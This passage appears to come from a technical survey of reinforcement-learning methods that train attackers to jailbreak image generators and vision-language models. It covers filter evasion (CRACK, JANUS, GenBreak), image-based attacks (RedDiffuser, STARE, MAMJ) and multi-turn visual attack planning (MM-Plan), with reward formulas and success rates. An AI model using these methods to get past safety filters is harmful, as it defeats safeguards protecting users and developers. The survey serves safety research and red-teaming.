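| fal.ai, nudity | 30% | 22% | 3% |
| fal.ai, violence | 80% | 74% | 8% |
| fal.ai, hate | 75% | 90% | 3% |
| Stability AI, nudity | 47% | 0% | 0% |

The violence and hate results on fal.ai provide little evidence about evasion, because that service let through at least 95% of prompts from every method. Its nudity filter was active, but with 100 prompts per method, the gap between 30% and 22% could be due to chance. GenBreak's clearest successes are its nudity results on Leonardo.Ai and Stability AI, where the curiosity-driven attacker got nothing harmful through. Wang and colleagues later tested nudity prompts on two newer services, using a judge that was not used in the reward, and report that GenBreak still did best.

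### Doing without an attacker model

Training GenBreak's attacker by reinforcement learning took about 60 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each generator and category. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, March 2026) avoids this by not training a language model, and returns to working on one request at a time.

JANUS builds two probability distributions over prompts. Prompts from the harmful distribution, N_t, stay close in meaning to the forbidden request. Prompts from the clean distribution, N_c, stay close to a version of the request without its explicit words. The policy is a mixture of the two:

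p_α = α · N_t + (1 − α) · N_c

Reinforcement learning adjusts only α, a number between 0 and 1. At 1, all prompts come from the harmful distribution, and at 0, all come from the clean one. The reward for a prompt *p* is

R(*p*) = pass(*p*) · harm(*p*) − log p_α(*p*)

The first part of the reward is zero if a filter blocks the attempt and otherwise equals the image's harm score. The second part is higher for unlikely prompts, which keeps the search varied. The reward has no term for meaning because the two distributions are supposed to keep the prompts on the subject.

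The optimiser is neither PPO nor GRPO. Zheng and colleagues describe it only as a lightweight policy gradient, but their update rule is the basic one known as REINFORCE:

change in α ∝ average of R(*p*) · (N_t(*p*) − N_c(*p*)) / p_α(*p*)

α rises when prompts typical of the harmful distribution earn high rewards and falls when prompts typical of the clean distribution earn higher ones. The rule, like SneakyPrompt's, does not subtract an expected reward.

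Zheng and colleagues prove that the mixture's prompts are, on average, at least as similar to the forbidden request as prompts from the less similar of the two distributions. This bound holds for any weighted average and does not guarantee high similarity. It also applies only to the text of the prompts, not to the generated images.

In this formula, each prompt comes from one distribution or the other, so the mixture's average of pass times harm cannot be better than that of the better distribution alone. Only the variety term favours an α between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report that a learned α did better than every fixed value they tried. This may be because JANUS learns α separately for each request, or because it benefits from the prompts it tries while learning. Their experiment does not separate these explanations.

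#### What JANUS saves

JANUS does not need the memory that an attacker model would occupy, but it is slower than some alternatives. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, it took an average of 88 seconds per successful prompt, compared with 82 for SneakyPrompt and 54 for PGJ, in which an untrained language model rewrites the request. It was much faster than MMA, which took 1,551 seconds, and a related method, which took 1,098.

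Zheng and colleagues argue that a strong trained attacker typically needs tens of billions of parameters. Reason2Attack used 8 billion and GenBreak 1 billion, so the reduction in size compared with those two is smaller than they suggest. JANUS also has to run again for each request, whereas a trained attacker can be reused. It takes 88 seconds per successful prompt, so producing about 2,500 takes as long as the 60 hours GenBreak needs to train one attacker, although the hardware and the tests of success differ.

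On open-source generators, with eight images per prompt, JANUS had a success rate of 43% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 58% on Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 25% and 24% for the best competitor. It almost always failed on commercial services, with success rates of 3.4% on DALL·E 3 and 2.6% on Midjourney. In the paper's main comparison, the best competitor reached 2.1% on DALL·E 3, but JANUS's small lead there is uncertain because a second table lists the full version of JANUS at 1.4%.

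### When filters disagree

All these attackers face several filters at once but learn mostly from the filters' combined output. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* that this hides conflicts between filters. Their attack, CRACK, appeared in September 2026.

Suppose a text filter and an image filter each give an attempt a risk score between 0 and 1 and block anything above 0.5. The numbers here are invented:

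| Attempt | Text risk | Image risk | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | Both filters block it |
| Rewrite A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | The image filter blocks it |
| Rewrite B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.93 | It passes |

A reward that favours a low sum ranks rewrite A above rewrite B, although only B passes. Rewrite A also looks like a large improvement on the original, but it has replaced one problem with another. The attacker may keep making similar rewrites because the sum does not show which filter is blocking the prompt. A pass-or-block reward ranks B first but gives the original and rewrite A the same score, so it provides no guidance until a rewrite passes.

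Wen and colleagues express the conflict mathematically. Let *f* and *g* be the risk scores of two filters, and let ∇*f* and ∇*g* be the directions in which those scores rise fastest. If the attacker takes a small step of size ε in the direction that lowers *f* fastest, the other score becomes

g(new) ≈ g(old) − ε · (∇*f* · ∇*g*)

When the two directions point partly against each other, their product is negative and *g* goes up. This holds for small steps and smooth scores. A keyword list does not give a smooth score, and rewriting a prompt is a large step, so the formula explains the idea but does not predict the effect of a particular rewrite.

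Each added filter also leaves fewer prompts that work. Wen and colleagues generated 10,000 random paraphrases of forbidden requests and counted those that passed and stayed on the subject. The share was 12.3% with text filtering alone, 2.7% with an image filter, and 0.4% with a filter that checks text and image together. At 0.4%, an attacker using GRPO with groups of eight would get no signal from a pass-or-block reward in about 97% of groups.

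#### How CRACK chooses a strategy

CRACK's policy is a small network that chooses among five rewriting strategies, much as RL-JACK's does for text models. An existing language model, DeepSeek V3, carries out the chosen strategy, and its weights stay fixed during training.

The attacker has black-box access and cannot see which of the target's filters blocked a prompt. It therefore runs its own substitute checks: a keyword list, a language model that rates risk, and a measure of similarity to unsafe concepts. Each check's result becomes part of the state, so the policy can learn to choose a strategy based on which check flagged the prompt. This works only to the extent that the substitutes resemble the real filters.

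The training algorithm is an actor-critic method, which, like PPO, learns a value function alongside the policy. The reward has two parts:

- a fixed bonus if the prompt passes all the checks, and an equal penalty if it does not;
- a graded score from a judge, which measures whether the latest rewrite made progress even if it did not pass.

Even with the graded part, the reward is still a single sum, so CRACK handles the conflict mainly through the state, which keeps the filters separate. The judge's score is also flawed. It combines a language model's rating with a measure of how far the prompt has moved from an unsafe concept. Only the rating takes into account whether the harmful intent survives. The distance measure has the larger weight, and it also rewards a prompt for becoming harmless.

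#### The evidence for CRACK

To test for conflict between filters, Wen and colleagues ran each strategy alone against five filters. One strategy succeeded 71% of the time against a keyword list and 56% against an image classifier. Another succeeded 65% of the time against the image classifier and 53% against a combined text-and-image filter. Strategies therefore worked better against some filters than others, but these results do not show that evading one filter raises the risk score of another. Showing that would require scores from both filters for the same prompt before and after a rewrite.

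On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the combined filter, CRACK succeeded on 76% to 83% of requests, depending on the set of prompts. The best competing method on each set succeeded on 43% to 55%. When Wen and colleagues replaced the learned choice of strategy with a fixed rule, the success rate fell by 24 to 31 percentage points across three filters and three sets of prompts. This is good evidence that choosing the strategy by reinforcement learning helps.

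Other results from the same experiment are harder to interpret. On one set of prompts, the success rate fell from 83% to 44% when the stand-in filters were removed, but only to 60% when the judge was removed as well. This does not fit the claim that each part contributes separately, and Wen and colleagues do not explain it.

CRACK's headline figure of 99.63% comes from prompts that had already succeeded once and were sent again to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with one added text filter. A high figure is expected here, because SneakyPrompt's prompts also kept working when reused against text filters. On DALL·E 3, CRACK succeeded on 39% to 49% of requests at first use, and 22% to 25% of the successful prompts worked again.

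### The four attacks side by side

| Attack | Action | Reward | Access | Targets | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason2Attack, Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning and a whole prompt | Length, passing and similarity to the request | Black-box | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3, FLUX, DALL·E 3, Midjourney | 90% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 within six prompts, 68% on DALL·E 3 |
| GenBreak, Wang and colleagues | A whole prompt | Harm, passing, clean wording, diversity and readability | Sees blocked images in training, black-box on commercial services | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3 Medium, three commercial services | 30% to 70% for nudity on the commercial services, one attempt each |
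| JANUS, Zheng and colleagues | A prompt drawn from a mixture of two distributions | Passing times harm, plus variety | Black-box | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and XL, DALL·E 3, Midjourney | 43% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, about 3% on DALL·E 3 |
| CRACK, Wen and colleagues | One of five rewriting strategies | Pass or block, plus a graded judge score | Black-box, with the attacker's own stand-in filters | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL, DALL·E 3, Midjourney | 76% to 83% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a combined filter, 39% to 49% on DALL·E 3 |

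The last column can't be used to rank the attacks, because none of the four papers tested its attack against the other three. All four tested SneakyPrompt, and its results show how much the test conditions differ. On DALL·E 3, Zheng and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.7% for SneakyPrompt with eight images per prompt, while Wen and colleagues measured between 21% and 26%. That gap is wider than most gaps between competing attacks in either paper's DALL·E 3 results.

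## 2025–2026: images as the attack on models that read images

The attacks described so far target image generators. Attacks on vision-language models can also include pictures, and researchers have trained two kinds of attacker to carry them out. One is an image generator that learns to make pictures that elicit harmful answers from the target. The other is a language model or vision-language model that plans the attack and uses ordinary tools to make or edit the pictures.

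### Why an image changes the problem

A vision-language model usually joins an image encoder to an existing language model. If developers did most of the safety training with typed requests, the model may refuse a typed request but answer it when part of it arrives as a picture. An attacker can also split the meaning of a request between text and a picture. Each part then looks harmless to a filter that checks only that part, and only the model that combines them receives the whole request.

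Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested how far safety training carries over to images. Without using reinforcement learning, they built four attacks that conveyed harmful requests through pictures, made text-only versions for comparison, and tried them on six recent models with several attempts per request.

One attack put the request into an invented code. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded 40.9% of the time as a picture and 10.7% as text, as we would expect if the model's safety training had covered text better than images. But on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same attack did about equally well as a picture (14.5%) and as text (15.1%). An attack based on riddles worked better as text on all five models with results for both versions. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded 39.6% of the time as text and 13.8% as a picture. Across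 all four attacks, the picture did better than the text in 11 of 23 comparisons.

Images are therefore not a weaker channel in general. The gaps differ between models and between attacks on the same model. Azulay and colleagues also found that some picture attacks failed because the model misread the picture, so these attacks could work better as models get better at reading images. Unlike a fixed attack, an attacker that learns from the target's answers can adjust to these differences.

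### Denoising as a sequence of actions

Reinforcement learning makes good actions more likely, which requires the probability of each action taken. This is simple to get from a language model, which assigns a probability to every word, but the probability of a whole picture produced by a diffusion model is hard to calculate.

The solution is to treat every denoising step as an action. An existing algorithm called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) sets up the problem as follows:

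- the state is the image description *c*, the number of the step and the current noisy picture *x*ₜ;
- the action is the slightly cleaner picture that comes next, *x*ₜ₋₁;
- the policy is the generator itself, which gives a probability p(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *x*ₜ, *c*) for each possible next picture;
- the reward is zero after every step except the last, when the finished picture receives its score *R*.

At each step, the generator calculates a best guess for the next picture and adds a little random noise to it. The noise turns the next picture into a random draw from a bell curve around the best guess, and the probability of that draw is easy to calculate. Leaving aside the correction for reusing pictures from a slightly older version of the generator, the update is

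change in the generator ∝ *R* · sum over all steps of ∇ log p(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *x*ₜ, *c*)

where ∇ log p is the direction that makes the chosen step more probable. A picture with a high score makes every step that led to it more likely.

All the steps share one reward, which does not show which steps mattered. If step 5 put a threatening figure into the picture and step 30 sharpened a patch of grass, both get the same credit. Over many pictures, the effect of useless changes averages out, but the training result does not show when the harmful content appeared.

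### RedDiffuser: training the image generator

*RedDiffuser* (Wang and Ma, 2026; early version March 2025) applied DDPO to Stable Diffusion 1.5 to attack LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. LLaVA had to continue the beginning of a sentence that might lead to insults, threats or other toxic language. The text stayed fixed, and the attacker controlled only the accompanying image.

This is a mild form of jailbreak, because it can succeed without the target giving forbidden instructions. Wang and Ma describe it as an audit of whether harmful context weakens a model's safeguards. The attacker needs full access to its own image generator but only black-box access to the target.

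The method has two stages. In the first, a language model writes an image description, Stable Diffusion draws it, and the target model continues the sentence given the picture. The Detoxify classifier scores the continuation for toxicity. The search keeps each new description that raises the score and stops when one fails to. In the second stage, reinforcement learning changes Stable Diffusion so that the same descriptions produce different pictures.

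The reward in the second stage is

*R* = toxicity + λ · alignment

Toxicity is the average of Detoxify's scores for six kinds of toxic language in the target's answer. Alignment is how closely the target's brief description of the picture matches the original description. The weight λ sets how much alignment counts. Without the alignment term, the generator could drift towards pictures unrelated to their descriptions, though in practice the drift was modest. A separate measure of how well pictures match their descriptions fell from 44.5 to 41.9 without the term and was 44.8 with the largest weight.

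#### How much the training added

Wang and Ma took 1,199 sentence openings from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set. They trained on the first 132 and kept the rest to test generalisation. The table gives the share of answers that Detoxify counted as toxic in at least one way.

| Picture sent with the sentence | 132 training sentences | Remaining sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 70.5% |
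| Stable Diffusion, first description | 55.7% | 76.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, description found by search | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| Trained generator, four values of λ | 61.8% to 68.7% | 78.3% to 79.5% |

Wang and Ma report that the trained generator produces increases of up to 10.7 percentage points on the training sentences and 8.9 on the rest, compared with using no picture. An ordinary picture accounts for 6.1 of the 8.9 points, the search for 0.9 and reinforcement learning for 1.9.

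On the training sentences, reinforcement learning added 4.6 points at the best value of λ, or about six more toxic answers. At the other three values, the trained generator did slightly worse than the search alone. The Perspective API, a classifier that the training did not use, showed gains of zero to 3.8 points there, which is some evidence that the generator did not merely learn Detoxify's mistakes. Still, the gains over the search are small enough that repeating the training could change them noticeably.

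Given the same descriptions, the trained generator did produce more menacing, mocking or sexually suggestive images than Stable Diffusion. The target may have continued these sentences so readily that even a hostile picture made little difference.

#### Passing an image filter

Wang and Ma also put two filters in front of the target, Stable Diffusion's own image filter and a vision-language model that looked for sexual, violent or otherwise unsuitable content. If either filter blocked the picture, the target gave no answer. They then made a filter-aware version of the attack, which searched for new descriptions and gave the toxicity reward only when the picture passed both filters.

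| Generator | Pictures that passed both filters | Toxic answers, all attempts | Toxic answers, pictures that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 50.0% | 37.5% | 75% |
| RedDiffuser | 54.1% | 38.3% | 71% |
| RedDiffuser, filter-aware | 94.5% | 69.4% | 73% |

The last column follows from the other two and is nearly constant. The filter-aware generator drew more toxic answers because more of its pictures got through, and each picture that passed was no more effective than before. Because the filter-aware version also had new descriptions, the test does not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. (Wang and Ma give the gain in the pass rate as 40.4% over Stable Diffusion. That is the gap in points to the ordinary version of RedDiffuser, and the gap to Stable Diffusion is 44.5 points.)

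Across both sets of sentences, LLaVA gave toxic answers to about 69% from the text alone, almost the same as the overall 69.4% with pictures. An attacker who only wanted a toxic answer could have left the picture out and done equally well. The experiment is better evidence that a generator can learn to satisfy image filters than that the pictures are dangerous.

#### Transfer to other models

The pictures made for LLaVA also led other models to give more toxic answers. The share of toxic answers rose from 76.2% without a picture to 81.3% with one on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model, and from 15.0% to 41.9% on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters.

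The large increase on Llama does not show that RedDiffuser's training transferred, because Wang and Ma compared these results only with a text-only baseline. On LLaVA, most of the gain for new sentences came from adding any picture at all. Testing Llama with ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures would show whether the increase depends on RedDiffuser's training or only on the presence of an image.

### STARE: editing the text and training the generator

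In *STARE* (ICML 2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues used the same task but trained two policies together. The first edits the sentence by making a limited change to its embedding, and a separate program turns the new embedding back into words. The second, a newer image generator called Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, draws the edited sentence.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally turns its starting noise into a picture without adding further randomness. Each step would then have only one possible outcome, and reinforcement learning would have nothing to choose between. During training, Mao and colleagues therefore add noise to every step:

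next picture = current picture − velocity · Δt + σ · ε

The velocity, which training adjusts, is the direction in which the generator moves the picture. Δt is the length of the step, ε is random noise, and σ sets the strength of the noise.

Both policies are trained with GRPO. The editor writes several versions of a sentence, and the generator draws several pictures for each version. GRPO scores each edit by comparing the average result of its pictures with the averages for the other edits, and scores each picture by comparing it with all the pictures made from the same original sentence. As in RedDiffuser, the reward combines the toxicity of the target's answer with how well the picture matches its description. The editor also gets a reward for staying close in meaning to the original sentence.

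#### What the 68% improvement means

Mao and colleagues report a 68% relative improvement in attack success rate over the best existing methods. On a newer version of LLaVA, the success rate rose from 18.6% with ART, the strongest existing attack they tested, to 31.4% with STARE.

STARE trains the image generator and ART does not, so it is fairer to compare STARE with a generator that Mao and colleagues trained with DDPO, using the same access. The table gives the share of answers that contained any kind of toxic language, with STARE at its best setting for each target.

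| Attack | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 5.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Text and an ordinary picture | 11.2% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| ART | 18.6% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| Generator trained with DDPO | 27.8% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| STARE | 31.4% | 21.5% | 16.0% |

On LLaVA, STARE beat DDPO by 3.5 points, but only with the best of three weights for the alignment term. With the other two, the lead was 1.1 and 0.7 points. Training the generator with GRPO but without the editor gave 25.6%, slightly less than DDPO, so GRPO alone does not explain STARE's advantage.

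The same test provides the clearest evidence that training the generator matters. With the sentences left unedited, training raised the success rate from 11.2% for ordinary pictures to 25.6%. RedDiffuser's gain was much smaller, but its target already gave toxic answers to more than half the sentences without any picture, which left less room for an increase. STARE drew its sentences from all of RealToxicityPrompts and trained on 10,000 of them.

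The editor makes the full system's results harder to interpret, because some of the extra toxicity may come from the edited text. In the published examples, the edited sentences are more hostile than the originals, and the target's answers continue the edited versions. With an untrained generator, the editor alone reached 22.0%.

STARE also worked to some degree on models that had no part in its training. Mao and colleagues tested it on Qwen, Gemini and GPT-5.4. On GPT-5.4, it succeeded 13.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for DDPO and 4.8% for ordinary pictures. Its success rates on all three models were well below its 31.4% on LLaVA, and they were lower on the two closed models than on the open Qwen model. With a different image generator, FLUX.1-dev, its success rate on LLaVA fell to 17.8%, still higher than ART's 11.4% in the same test.

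#### When harmful meaning forms

Diffusion models tend to settle a picture's overall content and layout in the early steps and its details in the later ones. Mao and colleagues tested whether the steps also differ in how much they affect the toxicity of the target's final answer. They made small random changes to the picture at different steps and measured how much the toxicity changed.

With an untrained generator, the sensitivity was weak and spread over many steps. After STARE's training, it was concentrated in two periods. Threats and identity-based attacks depended mostly on the early steps, and insults and obscenity mostly on the late ones. These labels describe the target's written answer, so the analysis shows which steps influence that answer, not whether the half-finished picture contains an insult or a threat.

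This correlation could be an accident of the measurement. As a stronger test, Mao and colleagues cancelled the trained generator's updates in steps 1 to 15, steps 21 to 40, or both, and recounted the toxic answers.

| Kind of toxic answer | Full attack | Early steps cancelled | Late steps cancelled | Both cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 4.4% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| Attack on identity | 6.1% | 2.3% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
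| Insult | 16.0% | 15.6% | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Obscenity | 29.7% | 22.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| Any | 31.4% | 23.8% | 25.2% | 18.9% |

Threats and attacks on identity fell by about 60% when the early steps were missing and hardly changed without the late ones. Insults showed the opposite pattern. This is good evidence that the early and late steps have different effects, because all kinds of toxicity should have fallen together if cancelling steps had simply spoiled the pictures.

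Obscenity fits this pattern less well. Mao and colleagues assign it to the late steps, but it fell by a quarter when they cancelled the early steps and by a third when they cancelled the late ones. It was also the most common kind of toxic answer, so the clear separation between early and late steps applies mainly to the rarer kinds. The rates for threats and identity attacks were only a few dozen answers per thousand sentences.

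The attack's design may explain part of the pattern. The editor changes the picture's subject, which is set early in generation. When Mao and colleagues removed the editor, the early peaks disappeared. When they kept the editor but left the generator untrained, the sensitivity did not separate into the two periods. They conclude that the pattern depends on both policies. They tested the timing on only one image generator and only for toxic language, so it may differ for other generators and other kinds of harm.

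Mao and colleagues suggest that developers could build safety checks for the image-generation steps where harmful content forms. A company could run these checks inside its own image generator, but they would not protect a vision-language model against this attack, because the attacker runs the generator on their own computer and sends the model only the finished picture.

### MM-Plan: planning a whole conversation

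An attacker who already has a picture containing the necessary information does not need to train a generator. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and distinguishes it from earlier attacks in which the image only carries a request that could be written as text, such as a picture of a typed request. A program that reads text in images can recover such a request, and a text filter can then block it.

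In a visual exclusivity attack, the harmful information is in the relationships between the parts of an image, such as a technical drawing or a floor plan. The accompanying question can be harmless. Zhang and colleagues define the attack by three conditions. Let *q* be the question, *I* the image and *D* a written description of the image with at most 512 tokens. *J* is 1 if an answer fulfils the harmful goal and 0 otherwise.

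| Condition | What the model receives | Average of *J* |
|---|---|---|
| The text is not enough | *q* | About 0 |
| The image makes it possible | *q* and *I* | Well above 0 |
| A description cannot replace the image | *q* and *D* | About 0 |

The first and third conditions use a text-only model and also cover rewordings of the question. The third depends on the length limit, since a longer or better description might contain enough of the drawing to answer the question. It is still a useful standard because many operators might use a short caption to screen images.

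Zhang and colleagues collected VE-Safety, a set of 440 image-request pairs in 15 categories of harm. They used 80 pairs for training, 40 for validation and 320 for testing.

#### One plan per attempt

The attacker, MM-Plan, is a vision-language model with only 4 billion parameters. Given the image and the goal, it writes a plan for the whole conversation before the first message, including any edits to the image, such as cropping. A program then carries out the plan step by step. In reinforcement-learning terms, the model is the policy and the complete plan is its action.

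Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for this design. An attacker that chooses one message at a time may neglect early messages because they may earn no reward of their own. Planning also saves queries. Trying three options at every turn of a five-turn conversation would create 3⁵ = 243 possible conversations, while three complete five-turn plans take only 15 messages.

The fixed plan uses fewer messages than exploring every branch, but an attacker that works turn by turn could instead sample three conversations from start to finish, using 15 messages. The fixed plan also prevents the attacker from changing course when the target refuses or misunderstands.

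GRPO compares several plans for the same image and goal. Their reward is

*R* = valid · (success + progress − α · turns − β · drift)

A judge model rates how fully the conversation achieved the goal (success) and how much each turn contributed to it (progress). The turns term is the share of permitted turns the plan used, and drift is 1 if the conversation abandoned the goal altogether. A plan the program cannot read gets zero. The weights α and β scale the two penalties.

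#### Results on eight targets

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three open and five closed models. They compared it with other attacks, including FigStep, which puts written requests into images, and Crescendo, which makes increasingly harmful requests over a text conversation.

| Target | Direct request | Untrained planner | Best competitor | MM-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 13.4% | 18.1% | 25.6% | 64.4% |
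| InternVL3-8B | 27.2% | 34.7% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9% | 22.5% | 33.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 9.4% | 14.4% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.7% | 8.1% | 15.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 9.7% | 24.4% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7% | 11.9% | 15.9% | 43.8% |

MM-Plan had the highest success rate on every target, 1.4 to 4.5 times that of the best competitor. The comparison with the untrained planner is more informative, because the same small model wrote the plans before and after training. Against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, training raised its success rate from 9.7% to 46.3%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was also easier to attack than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

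The planner did more than memorise its training requests. Of the 320 test pairs, 106 combined a training request with a new image, and in the other 214 both the request and the image were new. On Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the success rates were 48.1% and 45.3% respectively.

A planner trained on Qwen3-VL-8B transferred only partly to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It succeeded 29.7% of the time, three times the rate of the untrained planner but well below the 46.3% of a planner trained on Claude. The Claude-trained planner succeeded 50.6% of the time on Qwen, almost as often as the planner trained on Qwen. Attacks that work on the better-defended model apparently also work on the weaker one.

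#### Which parts of MM-Plan mattered

The tests of the reward show the sparse-reward problem clearly.

| Training | Qwen3-VL-8B | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 9.7% |
| Success or failure only | 30.6% | 10.3% |
| Graded success | 38.8% | 25.3% |
| Graded success and drift penalty | 42.5% | 30.6% |
| Graded success and progress | 47.5% | 35.6% |
| All parts | 54.4% | 46.3% |

Training against Claude achieved almost nothing when the judge scored plans only as success or failure, because nearly all of them failed and GRPO had little to compare. The same reward helped against Qwen, where more of the first plans worked. Training against Claude became effective with the graded score, and the progress score added another 10 points.

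Zhang and colleagues also tested plans without image edits and report that the success rate dropped by 18.4% on Qwen and 27.5% on Claude. These figures are probably percentage points, since they give other differences that way. If so, the planner reached only about 19% on Claude without edits, less than FigStep, so the edits seem to have been essential there. The proposed explanation is that filters check each image separately and miss harm that becomes clear only over several turns.

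MM-Plan also uses a technique from FigStep by default for its final request. This blurs the distinction between images that only carry a harmful request and images that are the basis of the harm, although Zhang and colleagues report similar results when the planner uses only its own edits.

A larger planner with 8 billion parameters did better on Qwen (61.3%) but hardly any better on Claude (47.5%). Commercial models did not work as planners. GPT-5 refused to write a plan in all 320 cases, so an attacker needs an open model they can train. Zhang and colleagues have withheld the weights of their trained planner for this reason.

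#### Claude as judge and target

Claude 4.5 Sonnet was both a target and the judge, which could have distorted the scores if it treated its own answers differently from those of other models. To check, Zhang and colleagues had nine people rate each of 400 conversations, half of them from MM-Plan. Claude agreed with the human consensus on 92.3% of safety violations and 88.5% of verdicts about whether an answer gave usable help. Other judge models agreed with Claude on more than 97% of verdicts.

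Human raters disagreed with about one in ten of the answers that the judge labeled usable. That error is too small to explain the rise from 9.7% to 46.3%, but it matters more for small differences, such as the one between the two planner sizes.

### The Meta-Adaptive attacker

Most earlier attacks on vision-language models rewrite one prompt and picture until they work, then start over with the next request. In August 2026, Cui, Pang and colleagues introduced Meta-Adaptive Multimodal Jailbreaking (MAMJ) in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*. MAMJ instead trains the attacker on many requests, as Reason2Attack had done for image generators.

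The attacker is a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3-VL family. For each harmful request, it writes an image description and a text to accompany the image. A separate generator with frozen weights makes the image. The attacker never sees the image during training and learns from the target's response.

MAMJ improves the attacker in two stages. In the first, a separate critic language model analyzes failed attempts and rewrites the attacker's general instructions. The system keeps each new version only if it tests better than the previous one. The attacker's weights don't change in this stage, and even a batch in which every attempt failed is useful, because the critic model can still identify what went wrong. In the second stage, GRPO trains the attacker's weights while the instructions stay fixed.

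The reward in the second stage is

*R* = format · (*s* − 1) / 4

where *s* is a judge's score from 1 to 5 for how fully the answer meets the harmful request. The format term is 1 if the attacker's output includes its reasoning, an image description and a text, and 0 if any of them is missing. An incomplete output therefore earns nothing, however promising the rest of it is. Cui and colleagues count a score of 4 or 5 as success, but a 3 still earns half the maximum reward.

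#### Targets and competitors

Cui and colleagues trained MAMJ only against GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, then tested it without further training on Gemini 3 Pro Preview and ByteDance's Seed 2.0. The test requests came from MM-SafetyBench, a public set of 1,680 requests in 13 categories. The attacks IDEATOR and VisCo revise each attempt after seeing the target's answer. All the attacks used the same attacker model and image generator.

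| Target | FigStep | VisCo | IDEATOR | MAMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 54.2% | 61.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 14.4% | 48.0% | 56.7% | 79.3% |
| Seed 2.0 | 22.5% | 55.8% | 62.9% | 83.0% |

(The paper's summary gives slightly lower figures for MAMJ: 81.0%, 78.9% and 82.3%. It also states that MAMJ's largest lead is 24.1 points, while the detailed results give 22.6.)

MAMJ did almost equally well on all three target models, which is stronger transfer than STARE or MM-Plan achieved. However, IDEATOR's results were also similar across the three models, so some of the consistency may come from the test set. MAMJ also needed fewer rounds with the target than IDEATOR or VisCo.

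The gains varied widely by category. On GPT-4o, MAMJ and IDEATOR scored similarly on requests about illegal activity, at 87.6% and 89.7%. On requests about government decisions, MAMJ reached 85.2% and IDEATOR 26.9%. Government decisions, legal opinions and financial advice together account for about half of MAMJ's overall lead. Whether an answer in these areas is harmful depends heavily on the judge's standard, so the overall lead is less informative about dangerous instructions than it appears.

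GPT-4o was also the judge in both training and testing, so the attacker may have learned to exploit errors in its scoring. Cui and colleagues rescored the answers with Seed 2.0 and report that the ranking and success rates stayed nearly the same. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, but the check doesn't show whether people would agree with either model's scores.

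#### Instructions and weights

Cui and colleagues measured the effect of each stage on GPT-4o and repeated every test three times, which few papers in this field do.

| Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Generic instructions, untrained weights | 35.4% |
| Generic instructions, trained weights | 63.2% |
| Improved instructions, untrained weights | 68.7% |
| Improved instructions, trained weights | 82.0% |

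Better instructions alone helped slightly more than reinforcement learning alone, so an attacker who cannot afford to train a large model would still get most of the benefit. Reinforcement learning takes about 12 hours on 48 high-end graphics processors. It still adds 13 points to the result from better instructions, far more than the variation of about one point between repeated runs.

Another test shows why GRPO compares attempts at the same request. The success rate was 72.4% when Cui and colleagues instead compared each attempt with a running average of all rewards, and 76.8% when they compared it with everything else in the batch. Both alternatives rewarded the attacker for being given easy requests and penalized it for being given hard ones. Training on only the final output, without the reasoning, lowered the success rate by about 9 points.

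Because none of these tests removes the image, they show that the attacker improved overall, but not whether it learned to use images better or just to write more persuasive text. Zhang and colleagues' test without image edits partly answers this for MM-Plan.

### Control and access

All four attackers need only answers from the target, so they can work against closed models. They differ in which part of the attack the policy controls and in what other resources the attacker needs. The last two columns compare each trained attacker with a version without reinforcement learning.

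| Attack | What the policy controls | What else the attacker needs | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDiffuser | Each denoising step | An image generator that it can retrain | 64.1% on LLaVA-1.5, with searched descriptions | 61.8% to 68.7% |
| STARE | An edit to the sentence and each denoising step | An image generator that it can retrain | 11.2% on LLaVA-1.6, with ordinary pictures | 31.4% |
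| MM-Plan | A whole conversation, including edits to an image | A picture that contains the necessary information | 9.7% on Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |
| MAMJ | An image description and a text | An image generator that it can query | 68.7% on GPT-4o, with improved instructions | 82.0% |

A policy that controls the denoising steps can change details that are hard to put into words. Unlike a planner, it cannot change its approach to the request, but a planner depends on the pictures its tools provide. The success rates do not show which kind of control is more useful, because RedDiffuser and STARE tried to get their targets to write toxic sentences, while the two planners sought answers to harmful requests.

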